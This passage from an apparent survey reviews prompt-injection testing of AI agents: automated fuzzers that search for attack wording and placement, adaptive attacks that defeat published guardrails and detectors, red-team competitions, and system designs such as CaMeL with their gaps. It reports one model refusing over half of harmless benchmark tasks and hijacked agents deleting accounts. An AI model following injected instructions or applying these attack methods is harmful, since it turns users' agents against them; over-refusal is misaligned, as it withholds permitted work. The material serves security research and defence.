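Its usual error is to miss attacks, as happened with AgentDojo's two-part travel attack. In another example, from *AgentArmor* (2025), the attacker wants a copy of every unread email. The attack counts as successful only if all of them reach the attacker's server, so an agent that forwarded nine out of ten would pass as safe. The strict rule used in *Render Before Reading* (2026) also counts an agent as having resisted the attack if it sends money to the wrong account.

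Sometimes an agent takes no action because it is waiting. In trials for *Render Before Reading*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of zero under its default prompt. According to the logs, it had often put off payments with incomplete details, so part of its good score came from ordinary hesitation. The researchers then added a prompt telling the agent that it had enough information to act. A software error can also make an agent look safe. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a check that hits an error counts as not met, which is sensible as long as someone looks at the error log.

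False alarms are rarer but do occur. Cohen says the browser fuzzer has none because it counts only real clicks, but also mentions very simple agents that would click anything labelled as a button. Their clicks would be real, as in run 5, but wouldn't show that the planted text caused them. Running the agent on the same page without the planted text would show whether it clicks anyway.

Simple rules can't detect some harms, such as a summary that repeats an attacker's claim, so testers usually have a second language model read the output and judge it. These judges can be quite accurate. *VPI-Bench* (2025) compared a majority vote of model judges with human verdicts on 100 agent logs. The vote matched the human verdict 98% of the time on whether the agent had attempted the attacker's task, and 95% of the time on whether it had completed it.

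In *PISmith* (2026), the judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with two human annotators on 196 of 200 cases. In the other four, it accepted an attack that the annotators considered partial or ambiguous. *PISmith* treats this as a false-positive rate of at most 2%, but that figure divides the four errors by all 200 cases instead of by the failed attacks alone. If half of the attacks had failed, the rate would be 4%.

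Error rates of this size matter much more in a fuzzing loop than in a single test. Suppose a judge marks 2% of failed attacks as successful, and a fuzzer makes 100 attempts against an agent that resists them all. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The fuzzer will keep any text falsely marked as successful and make more like it, so the search may drift towards text that triggers judge errors.

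Repeated attacks on chatbots have exploited the errors of automatic judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with human labels on 6,642 answers that chatbots gave to jailbreak attempts and plainly harmful requests. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. One of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request, and much of its apparent success came from the judge's errors. The sample was hard to judge because the researchers labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful. Whether an answer is harmful is also a vaguer question than whether an agent sent an email. The coin-flip figure therefore shouldn't be applied to agents, though repeated attempts exploit a judge's errors in the same way.

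The more careful recent tests combine rules and judges. *Beyond Instruction Override* uses rules wherever tool calls show the outcome. Where the outcome is free text, such as the body of an email, it gives a judge model only that text, asks the same yes-or-no question three times, and counts two "yes" answers as a yes. *LivePI* (2026) gives its judge the whole record of the run, along with any evidence from the system. It asks the judge separately whether the agent took steps towards the attacker's goal and whether the goal was achieved, so an attack like the one in run 3 would still appear in the results. It also instructs the judge not to count an attack merely because the planted text appears in the record.

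### AgentVigil: searching with a tree

Wang and colleagues' fuzzer is called AgentVigil (AgentFuzzer in an earlier version of the paper). It relies only on whether each attack succeeded, so it can test an agent whose workings are secret.

AgentVigil starts from a collection of known injection templates. In each round, a small model varies one of them by shortening, expanding or rephrasing it, writing something similar, or combining it with another. The fuzzer tries the new version on a sample of tasks and scores it on the share of tasks where it worked, with a bonus for tasks where every earlier version had failed. Wang and colleagues call this bonus "coverage". It rewards a broader range of successes but, unlike code coverage, can't show which behaviour the tests have not yet reached.

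The fuzzer also keeps a family tree of which text came from which, and uses it to choose what to vary next. Always choosing the best performer would mean ignoring newer texts that have had few chances. AgentVigil balances the two with a standard rule called UCB1, which in its general form gives each text the value

average score + *c* √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *N* is the number of tries so far, *n* the number that this text and its descendants have had, and *c* a constant that sets how much to favour the less tried. In an invented case, one text has an average score of 0.30 after 20 tries and another has 0.20 after 2. With *c* at 0.5, their values are about 0.50 and 0.82, so the fuzzer picks the second. If the second text keeps doing badly, its bonus shrinks and the fuzzer goes back to the first.

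On AgentDojo, with an agent running OpenAI's o3-mini, AgentVigil reached an attack success rate of 71%, compared with 38% for the benchmark's handwritten attacks. Most of that gain came from the starting templates, which scored 63% before any fuzzing. Ten rounds of fuzzing added the other 8 points. Fuzzing contributed more on VWA-adv, a set of tasks for web agents, where the target was GPT-4o. The handwritten attacks scored 36%, the starting templates 54% and the fuzzed attacks 70%, though the five best fuzzed texts on their own reached only 60%. Both fuzzing runs were small, with 30 new texts on AgentDojo and 100 on VWA-adv.

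Wang and colleagues then tried the five best texts on tasks that the fuzzer had not used, and counted an attack as successful if any of the five worked. Against o3-mini, the ASR was still 65%. The texts did much worse against some other models. On the unseen AgentDojo tasks, they succeeded 19% of the time against GPT-4o and 4% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 25% and 8% for handwritten attacks. Fuzzing one model can therefore produce attacks that make another look safer than it is. The low figure for Claude shows that attacks tuned to o3-mini rarely work on it, but measuring how well Claude resists fuzzing would require running the loop against Claude.

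The results against defences have the same limitation, because AgentVigil found its attacks with the defences switched off. Three simple defences from AgentDojo reduced the ASR on o3-mini from 71% to between 12% and 49%.

### MUZZLE: finding the place as well as the words

AgentVigil uses benchmarks that fix in advance where the planted text goes. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Rose and colleagues, 2026) searches for the location as well as the text. It tests web agents in The Zoo, a collection of imitation websites that includes a forum, a marketplace and a site for sharing code.

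MUZZLE first runs the agent on its ordinary task and records every exchange between the agent and its model. A language model then picks out the parts of each page that the agent focused on and ranks them as places for an attack, taking into account whether an ordinary visitor could write there and how much text would fit. The system puts a placeholder in the best spot and runs the agent again to see where the placeholder appears in the model's input. It can then test attack wordings on the model alone and run the full agent only with the promising ones.

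After a full run, a judge model decides whether the agent completed the attacker's goal, adopted it without completing it, or ignored it. The tester can add a fixed check, such as whether a deleted project's page is gone. If the attack failed, the judge looks for the reason. MUZZLE tries a different wording if the planted text reached the model and the agent ignored it, and a different place if the text was cut off or never seen. Knowing why an attack failed is far more informative than a yes or no, but the tester has to be able to read the traffic between the agent and its model.

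Syros and colleagues tested 20 combinations of attacker's goal, model and agent software, running each five times. Adding up their results gives 44 successful runs out of 100, which they report as 44 "distinct" attacks. A person confirmed each one. Nineteen of the combinations succeeded at least once. In two combinations, the planted text was on one site and the target was on another, and three of those ten runs succeeded. In one of the three, an agent that was supposed to be managing a code project logged in to an unrelated forum and deleted the user's account.

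When the planted goal was to delete a forum account, GPT-4o adopted it in all five runs but completed it in only one, because it tended to return to the user's task partway through. GPT-4.1 adopted the goal in four runs and completed it in all four. A check of only the final state would have made GPT-4o look much safer. Its outcomes were safer, but the check would not have shown how easily the planted text diverted it.

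Syros and colleagues also compared MUZZLE with WASP, an earlier benchmark with handwritten attacks. Over ten runs on each of three sites, MUZZLE's attacks succeeded 86.7% of the time and WASP's 20%. However, the researchers chose goals for which MUZZLE had already found a working attack, so the 86.7% measures how reliably its successes can be repeated, not how likely it is to find an attack in the first place.

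For one goal, Syros and colleagues tested the parts of MUZZLE separately, without letting it learn from failures. They combined three ways of choosing where to put the attack text with three ways of writing it, and ran each combination five times. Only the combination of MUZZLE's own placement and its own text succeeded, in two of five runs. The randomly chosen places were mostly ones the attacker couldn't edit, and the one fixed place, a title field, was too short for the text. The test was very small, but it suggests that a benchmark with badly chosen places could make an agent look safe for reasons unrelated to its guardrails.

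None of these agents had a dedicated defence against injection, but Syros and colleagues later ran several detectors on the pages the agents had seen. The second version of ProtectAI's detector caught 89.5% of the pages with planted text but also flagged 98.2% of the clean ones. Llama Prompt Guard 2 caught 3.4% of the pages with planted text.

A typical successful search took about 15 minutes, and more than a third of that time went to setting up and resetting the imitation sites. *SIR* (2026), a later system for agents that operate a whole computer, is meant to get more from each run by storing lessons from failed attacks and reusing them on other tasks.

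### Cohen's browser fuzzer and its figures

Cohen's fuzzer is simpler than MUZZLE. It runs inside the browser and starts with 248 templates. In about three rounds out of ten, it picks a template at random. In the others, it favours templates that have worked before, and a language model rewrites the chosen one after seeing the results of the last five attempts. The fuzzer opens the page in a new tab, starts the agent, and waits up to 30 seconds for it to click the marker link. Using a real browser lets the test include scripts that change a page after it loads and styling that hides text from a human reader, both of which a tester would miss by pasting the page's text into a model.

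According to the paper's abstract, all the AI browsers and browser extensions that Cohen tested blocked simple attacks, but by the tenth round "even the best-performing tools" failed in 58% to 74% of cases. The introduction presents this as an evaluation of products that millions of people use.

In the body of the paper, however, 58% to 74% is the range for all six unnamed tools in a table, not only the best. Cohen calls the table "illustrative" and its success rates "projected". The demonstration used a simplified browser assistant, "an in-house simulation", and Cohen writes that the results do not reflect any particular product's security.

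The projection also disagrees with Cohen's own formula. The introduction gives the chance of getting past a defence by round *i* as 1 − e^(−0.23*i*), and describes the 0.23 elsewhere as an empirical value. The two can be compared directly:

| Round | Cohen's table, six tools | Cohen's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0–8% | 50% |
| 5 | 19–31% | 68% |
| 10 | 58–74% | 90% |

Changing the 0.23 doesn't make the formula fit the table. A curve of this form rises fastest at the beginning, whereas the rates in the table start near zero and then climb steeply. Lowering the constant until the curve passes through 58% to 74% at round ten gives 23% to 33% at round three, still far above the table. A later version of the formula multiplies the exponential by the strength of the defence, which is at most 1 if it is a probability. With the same constant, that can only raise the chance of getting past the defence.

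Cohen's other numbers are no better supported. A comparison of three attack-writing models, which Cohen also labels illustrative, has 5, 8 and 15 successes in 100 attempts each, far from the rates in the abstract. Cohen suggests that a chi-square test, a standard check on whether such differences could be chance, might give 8.47 for this example. The formula printed in the paper gives 5.64, just below the usual threshold of 5.99. A breakdown of 28 successes by type of attack assigns 23% to one category, but no whole number out of 28 comes to 23%. The abstract also reports success rates of 73% for attacks on page summaries and 71% for attacks on question answering, but the body gives only ratings such as "very high" for these, based on an analysis of how the features work.

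Cohen also wrongly cites AgentFuzzer's 71% success rate as a result against an agent based on GPT-4. Wang and colleagues obtained it against o3-mini. On the same AgentDojo tasks, their attacks succeeded 22% of the time against GPT-4o.

Cohen's paper describes a fuzzer's design but does not measure the security of any product. The design is reasonable, and the fuzzer is public, so others can run it on real browsers. To support a claim like the one in the abstract, they would need to name each product and version and report how many attempts they made and how many ended in a click.

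## Published guardrails under attacks designed against them

In October 2025, 14 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which describes attacks on 12 guardrails, ten for prompt injection and two for jailbreaks. Most of the guardrails had near-zero attack success rates in their makers' own tests, but the researchers beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. Their attacks on the two jailbreak guardrails succeeded at least 96% of the time. They presented the work at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference, in 2026.

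### Ten guardrails against injection

Nasr and colleagues attacked eight of the ten guardrails with a search much like the fuzzers described above, using up to 800 queries per case. They ran it on 80 cases from AgentDojo's office, Slack and travel settings. They attacked the other two guardrails, StruQ and Data Sentinel, with a model trained by reinforcement learning.

The table shows results for the eight guardrails tested against the search. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, because Meta-SecAlign is itself a model. Static ASR is the share of cases in which AgentDojo's standard handwritten injection worked, and adaptive ASR is the share in which the search found at least one injection that worked.

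| Guardrail | Kind | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompt | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Detector | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Second run of the agent | 0% | 89% | 58% |
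| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% | 73% |

Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Nasr and colleagues write that static attacks on spotlighting and prompt sandwiching succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while attacks found by their search succeeded more than 95% of the time. However, the 1% figure is for spotlighting added to Meta-SecAlign, which had already been trained against injections. Static attacks on Meta-SecAlign alone succeeded 5% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting barely reduced the success rate of even static attacks.

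Nasr and colleagues conclude that these prompts offer no improvement over an undefended model, but their results support this for only three of the four models they tested. On the fourth, GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of cases without a guardrail and 47% with spotlighting. This difference may be partly luck, because results vary a lot from one search to the next.

Training models to resist injections worked little better. The search succeeded in every case against Llama 3.3, the model from which Meta-SecAlign was trained. Meta-SecAlign's extra training reduced that to 96% and raised the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37. StruQ failed in every case Nasr and colleagues tried, mostly against injections written to look like messages from the system.

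The search against the detectors had access to each detector's verdict and confidence score. Many of the injections it found read like routine office notices, with no obvious sign that they were meant to override the user. A detector could catch these only by flagging many real notices too. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but with it installed the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

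The other two guardrails depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel has a model repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably changed what the model is doing, so Data Sentinel flags the text. The trained attacker got past this check every time and made the target model do the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended model would.

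MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from an injection. On Llama 3.3, the search beat MELON in 76% of cases without a description of how MELON worked. When Nasr and colleagues added that description, the search soon found injections that took effect only during the real task, and its success rate rose to 95%. In this test, the attacker's success came mostly from repeated attempts and less from knowing the defence.

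Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the injections their search found. The guardrails therefore failed against known techniques in new wording, which are easier to defend against than new techniques.

### The human red team

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge paired one AgentDojo user task with one injection task. Participants typed an injection, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. They didn't know whether a guardrail was in place, and they kept submitting after their first success because shorter injections scored more points.

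According to Nasr and colleagues, the participants beat every challenge. They produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching and 69 on MELON. But the published tables list success rates of 0.0% for a few pairs of model and guardrail. This may be due to rounding, or to the competition's stricter scoring, which also required the agent to finish the user's task.

The share of submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of how much a guardrail helps. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% succeeded with spotlighting and 28.8% without it. Different people attempted each challenge a different number of times, and some were refining injections that already worked, so the higher share probably doesn't mean that spotlighting made the agent weaker. MELON reduced the share on five of six models, for example from 11.1% to 0.4% on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it made successful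 attacks rarer but didn't prevent them.

The search and the people in the competition both attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and guardrail. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29, while the search succeeded on 69%. That comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people tried and the search had one run. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

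### The argument for adaptive tests

The case against static tests has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A guardrail's security depends on how it does against the strongest attacker.
2. Injections written in advance don't come close to that attacker.
3. So a low ASR on such injections is no evidence that a guardrail is robust.

The first premise is a standard assumption in computer security, where attackers choose the weakest point. Willison (2025) calls a 99% detection rate "a failing grade" in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

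Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed large amounts of computing because they were testing whether the guardrails could be broken, not how many resources it would take. Real attackers have limited resources, but the successful searches needed few queries. The median number before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and guardrail.

A better objection is that someone who emails a stranger's agent usually can't see its reasoning or its detector's confidence score. An attacker can practise on a personal copy of the same product, but that works less well if the victim's setup is private, and some attackers don't practise at all. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks, and a mail provider that blocks thousands of copied injections has prevented real harm. The first premise is therefore most convincing where a single successful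 attack would do serious harm, as with an agent that can make payments.

There is strong evidence that a system can block every standard attack and still fail against attacks designed for it. Nasr and colleagues tested 32 combinations of model and guardrail, including models with no guardrail. The standard AgentDojo injection never worked against 12 of them, but the search for new attacks succeeded against those 12 in 47% to 89% of cases. The standard injection never worked on GPT-5 Mini even without a guardrail, so a developer who tested a useless guardrail on that model would have measured a perfect score.

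The conclusion is slightly too strong. The adaptive ASR averages 69% across the 12 combinations with a static ASR of zero, and 93% across the other 20. A low static score is therefore weak evidence that a system is harder to attack, but it isn't evidence that the system is safe. Eight of the 12 combinations used GPT-5 Mini, so the difference may mostly reflect that model. A high static score is good evidence that a guardrail doesn't work.

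Another objection is that developers install guardrails in layers, whereas Nasr and colleagues mostly tested them one at a time. They say that their attacks also beat several detectors used together, but give no figures. Their results do include a trained model with other guardrails on top:

| Added guardrail | Adaptive ASR with Llama 3.3 | Adaptive ASR with Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96% |
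| PIGuard | 61% | 64% |
| Model Armor | 82% | 82% |
| MELON | 95% | 84% |

Here the trained model added almost no protection to PIGuard or Model Armor, and a little to MELON. If the layers failed independently, adding one would multiply the attacker's difficulty. They probably fail together because a plausible office notice can fool both the detector and the model. Combining layers that fail for unrelated reasons, such as a detector and a limit on the agent's permissions, could still help.

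Some of these defences are available outside research. Model Armor is a Google product, and developers can download the detectors from Meta and Protect AI. But Nasr and colleagues didn't attack a complete commercial agent with all its guardrails, and the models are from 2025. Newer models vary widely in how well they resist attack, as the next section describes, so the 90% figures shouldn't be applied to today's agents. The flaw in static testing, however, doesn't depend on which model is tested.

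### From the first attempt to the fifteenth

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measures how much a model's apparent security depends on the number of attack attempts. The benchmark has 21 scenarios, such as an assistant reviewing expense claims while the attacker controls the text of one claim. In each "battle", one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker has access to its earlier attempts and the replies, but the defender starts each round without them, like an agent that handles each new email from a stranger separately.

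Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, for a total of 945 battles. The attack success rate here is the share of battles with at least one success:

| Defender | After 1 round | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rate was still rising at round 15, where the researchers stopped to limit the cost. (In their abstract for ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, Jain and colleagues give a range of 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds.)

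This rise alone doesn't show that the attackers learned anything. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, 15 independent attempts would have a 14% chance of at least one success, which is close to Gemini's figure. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three scenarios, in which every attacker had 15 attempts but only some could see the earlier ones. Attackers who could see them won 13 of 36 battles, and attackers who couldn't won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but 11 wins to none is still a large difference.

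The choice of attacker also mattered. Opus won 16.8% of its battles as an attacker, and GPT-5.4 won 5.4%. Together, the three attackers found about twice as many distinct working inputs as the best one alone, though with three times as many battles. A developer who tests against only one attacking model will probably miss many attacks that another would find.

Jain and colleagues got more encouraging results from a guardrail in the prompt, a paragraph telling the defender to trust the main text over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, the attacker's wins fell from 110 of 270 battles to 70. In a scenario where a forged message tries to get a scientific paper accepted, wins fell from 13 of 45 to none. In one where the attacker tries to extract a previous user's password, they stayed at 18 of 45. This difference is to be expected, since the instruction covers only contradictions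 and a request for a password needn't contradict anything. The instruction could also lead an agent to ignore a real correction that arrives late.

These results cover only text output, because the defenders had no tools. Only 11 of the 21 scenarios are indirect injections, and most combinations of scenario, attacker and defender had just five battles. A broader success check that searches the whole output for forbidden text counts 152 wins instead of 108, but some of those are cases where the defender only repeated the attacker's text.

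### How CaMeL avoids having to recognise attacks

All the guardrails Nasr and colleagues broke depend on a model responding correctly to an attacker's text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that no defence of this kind is likely to be dependable against a powerful attacker, and that developers should make the surrounding system safe even when the model fails. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* similarly advises developers to limit what an agent can do until better protection exists.

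CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the best-known design of this kind. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. As Willison explains, CaMeL handles the request in these steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: get the latest email, extract an address from it, send the reminder to that address.
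2. A special interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email. The planning model never sees it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from an email, and is therefore untrusted.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. If the policy allows reminders only to known contacts and the address is unknown, it can ask the user to approve the message.

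Because the plan is fixed in advance, an injection in the email can't add a step to it. Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity. It holds however the attacker words or revises the injection, so a new technique is no better than an old one. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests because this property meant their search was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen.

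The figures in *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates injections against each defence, fit this account. CaMeL had the same attack success rate on static and generated attacks, 1.8% with GPT-5.4-mini as the model and 0.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The injection can still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The program then runs as planned and sends the reminder to the attacker, unless the policy in step 5 stops it. Checking the data is a separate protection from fixing the plan and, unlike fixing the plan, requires someone to write rules.

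### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's main drawback is that the agent can no longer do some tasks. An ordinary agent can read a file and then decide what to do next, but CaMeL's planning model has to choose the steps in advance. If a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email, the planning model has to plan without seeing them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' design patterns also gain security by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

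Estimates of how much utility CaMeL loses vary. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an undefended agent, but *AutoDojo* found large drops in benign utility, from 77.2% to 52.6% with GPT-5.4-mini and from 63.2% to 28.1% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that turning on the policy checks halves CaMeL's utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. CaMeL also needs more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used about 2.8 times as much input and 2.7 times as much output as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task.

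The loss is greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for every pop-up and failed click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) report that it wrote much longer programs, averaging 40 branches compared with about 4 on AgentDojo. They report keeping up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure counts a task as done if any of five plans worked, which assumes there is a way to pick the right one. With a single plan, the agent completed 28% of the tasks.

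CaMeL's designers acknowledge that it also burdens users, who have to write and maintain its policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble with such policies himself.

### What CaMeL leaves uncovered

Some attacks succeed without adding a step to the agent's plan, as Choi and colleagues' forged records did. Foerster and colleagues describe another case, which they call branch steering. A plan for browsing the web usually includes a step for closing cookie notices, so an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can get the agent to click on it without changing the plan. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to check each click, but their attacks beat both defences.

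Policies are harder to write for such agents because the same click can have different effects. A rule can forbid sending email to strangers, but "click at this position" might close a window or delete a file.

CaMeL also relies on correct software. Garby and colleagues found that its interpreter updates a variable's secrecy label only on the branches that the program runs, so a skipped branch can leak secret information. They also found that the code that reruns failed programs can leak a secret one bit at a time. They built an alternative with security properties verified by a proof checker. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off.

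A survey, *SoK* (2026), adds that CaMeL relies on the user's request being trustworthy and the policies being correct, and that several permitted actions may combine into a harmful one. *INFUSE* tested a simplified "CaMeL-style" check on the commands an agent runs and found that it didn't measurably improve security, although Meta-SecAlign did in the same setting. The CaMeL result applies only to that simplified version, but developers who borrow one part of CaMeL shouldn't expect the guarantee of the full design.

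### When agents call other agents

CaMeL was designed for one agent, but many systems now have an orchestrator that passes parts of a task to specialised agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that such a system isn't secure even if every agent in it runs CaMeL.

In their demonstration, a user asked an orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicants' details from a database that contained an injection. CaMeL worked correctly at this step, and neither that agent's plan nor the orchestrator's changed. The orchestrator then put the summary into a message asking a third agent to send it. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model read the injection and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

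Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. They also prove that every system with two or more agents and at least one source of untrusted data has some request for which that data can affect the plan. They assume that any agent can be asked to use any of its tools and to pass the result to another tool or agent.

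The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message one agent sends another into two parts. The instruction goes to the receiving agent's planning model, and everything that came from a tool goes into named variables that the planning model can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool, and the data keeps its labels when it passes between agents. The orchestrator can therefore tell the third agent to send "the provided content" without showing that content to the agent's planning model.

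To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of the attacks worked without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that worked with CaMeL on each agent involved boundary laundering.

The 0.2% was measured on AgentDojo's static attacks, which nobody had designed to pass from one agent to another. An attacker who knew about the weakness could presumably do much better, as the demonstration suggests. The 0.0% for multi-CaMeL is more convincing because it matches an argument for why these attacks should fail. GPT-5.5 also scored 0.0% without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking that as proof of resistance to stronger attacks.

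The share of ordinary tasks completed fell considerably:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Claude Fable 5 refused more than half of the harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised AgentDojo as a security test. On the tasks it didn't refuse, its score fell from 91.1% to 84.4%. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the loss modest for the strongest models. That seems fair for Fable 5, but GPT-5.5 failed about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise do. On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, Fable 5 lost more than GPT-5.5 (20.5 points against 8). Better planning models seem to reduce the loss, but not reliably.

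Most of the failures happened because an agent needed an extra step that its plan didn't include. In others, an agent couldn't find the data it was asked for and returned something similar, such as figures for a different period. The orchestrator had already written its program and carried on with the wrong data.

Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers systems in which each agent takes instructions from only one other agent. Extending it to agents that share a memory or communicate as equals would need further work. Multi-CaMeL also uses CaMeL's interpreter, so it has the labelling flaw that Garby and colleagues found, and it doesn't prevent branch steering. All of these tests ran with the policy checks turned off, so they don't show how many tasks the agents would complete with them on.

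## How far frontier models differ in resistance

An agent without a design like CaMeL relies mostly on its model to resist injections, and some models resist far better than others. The best evidence of this difference comes from two public competitions that Gray Swan, an AI security company, held in 2025. In both, many people attacked models from many developers under the same rules. Newer models have since replaced those models, and most figures for the new ones come from their developers or from companies that sell security products.

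### The 2025 agent challenge

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long competition with 22 models and 44 scenarios. In each scenario, an agent had simulated tools and a policy, and participants tried to make it break the policy, for instance by getting it to open another patient's medical records. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. Automated judges scored the attempts, and the UK AI Security Institute, the main sponsor, ruled on appeals.

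Not all of these attacks were indirect injections. Sometimes the participant was the agent's user, as in a jailbreak, and sometimes the participant planted text in something the agent read, such as a log file. Planted text succeeded 27.1% of the time on average and direct attacks 5.7%. (These averages can't be shares of all attempts, because no model's rate per attempt was above 6.5%. The gap between them is more informative than their size.)

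On Gray Swan's (2025) leaderboard, the share of attack attempts that succeeded ranges from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 6.49% for Llama 3.3, the open model on which Meta-SecAlign is built. Larger size didn't help much. GPT-4.5, which Zou and colleagues describe as an order of magnitude larger than GPT-4o, had a rate of 2.58%, compared with 2.41% for GPT-4o. Longer thinking also made little difference. It lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate from 1.61% to 1.47%, but o3-mini's rate was higher at its high setting (4.75%) than at its normal one (4.23%).

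Every model failed in every scenario, even though these rates look low. The most resistant model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, faced 110,089 attempts, or about 2,500 per scenario. Its 1.47% failure rate works out to about 37 failures in an average scenario.

Zou and colleagues then built a benchmark, ART, from the successful attacks. They filtered the attacks with a stricter judge and kept up to five for each pair of model and scenario, for a total of 4,700. They tested these on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their policies in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, most models did so in nearly every scenario.

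"About 3%" and "nearly 100%" can both be true of the same models. The 3% is the success rate across all attempts in the competition, including beginners' tries and early drafts of attacks that worked later. The nearly 100% is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack from ART worked, and ART contains only attacks that had already worked on some model. Competitors mostly had to find their own attacks, while an attacker using ART starts with other people's successes. Those attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. Neither figure is the probability that someone will hijack a particular agent, which is discussed in a later section.

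### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan's second competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, tested only indirect attacks. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

Each scenario began with a prepared conversation in which a user had given an agent an ordinary task. Participants played the attacker and wrote the text for a fixed part of one outside source, such as the body of an email or an advertisement on a web page. Before writing, they read the conversation and knew which action they had to make the agent take. They could see which tools the agent had used so far, but not the full definitions of its tools. The agent then had one turn, which could include several tool calls.

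The harmful action was always related to the agent's task. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker must use text in a marketing email to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

To succeed, an attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final reply to the user. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two judges. One was code that compared the agent's actions with the target action. The other was a language model that scored the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including concealment, and every score had to be above 7. Seven scenarios used only the code and two used only the model. Dziemian and colleagues based the threshold on earlier competitions and did not tune it to this one.

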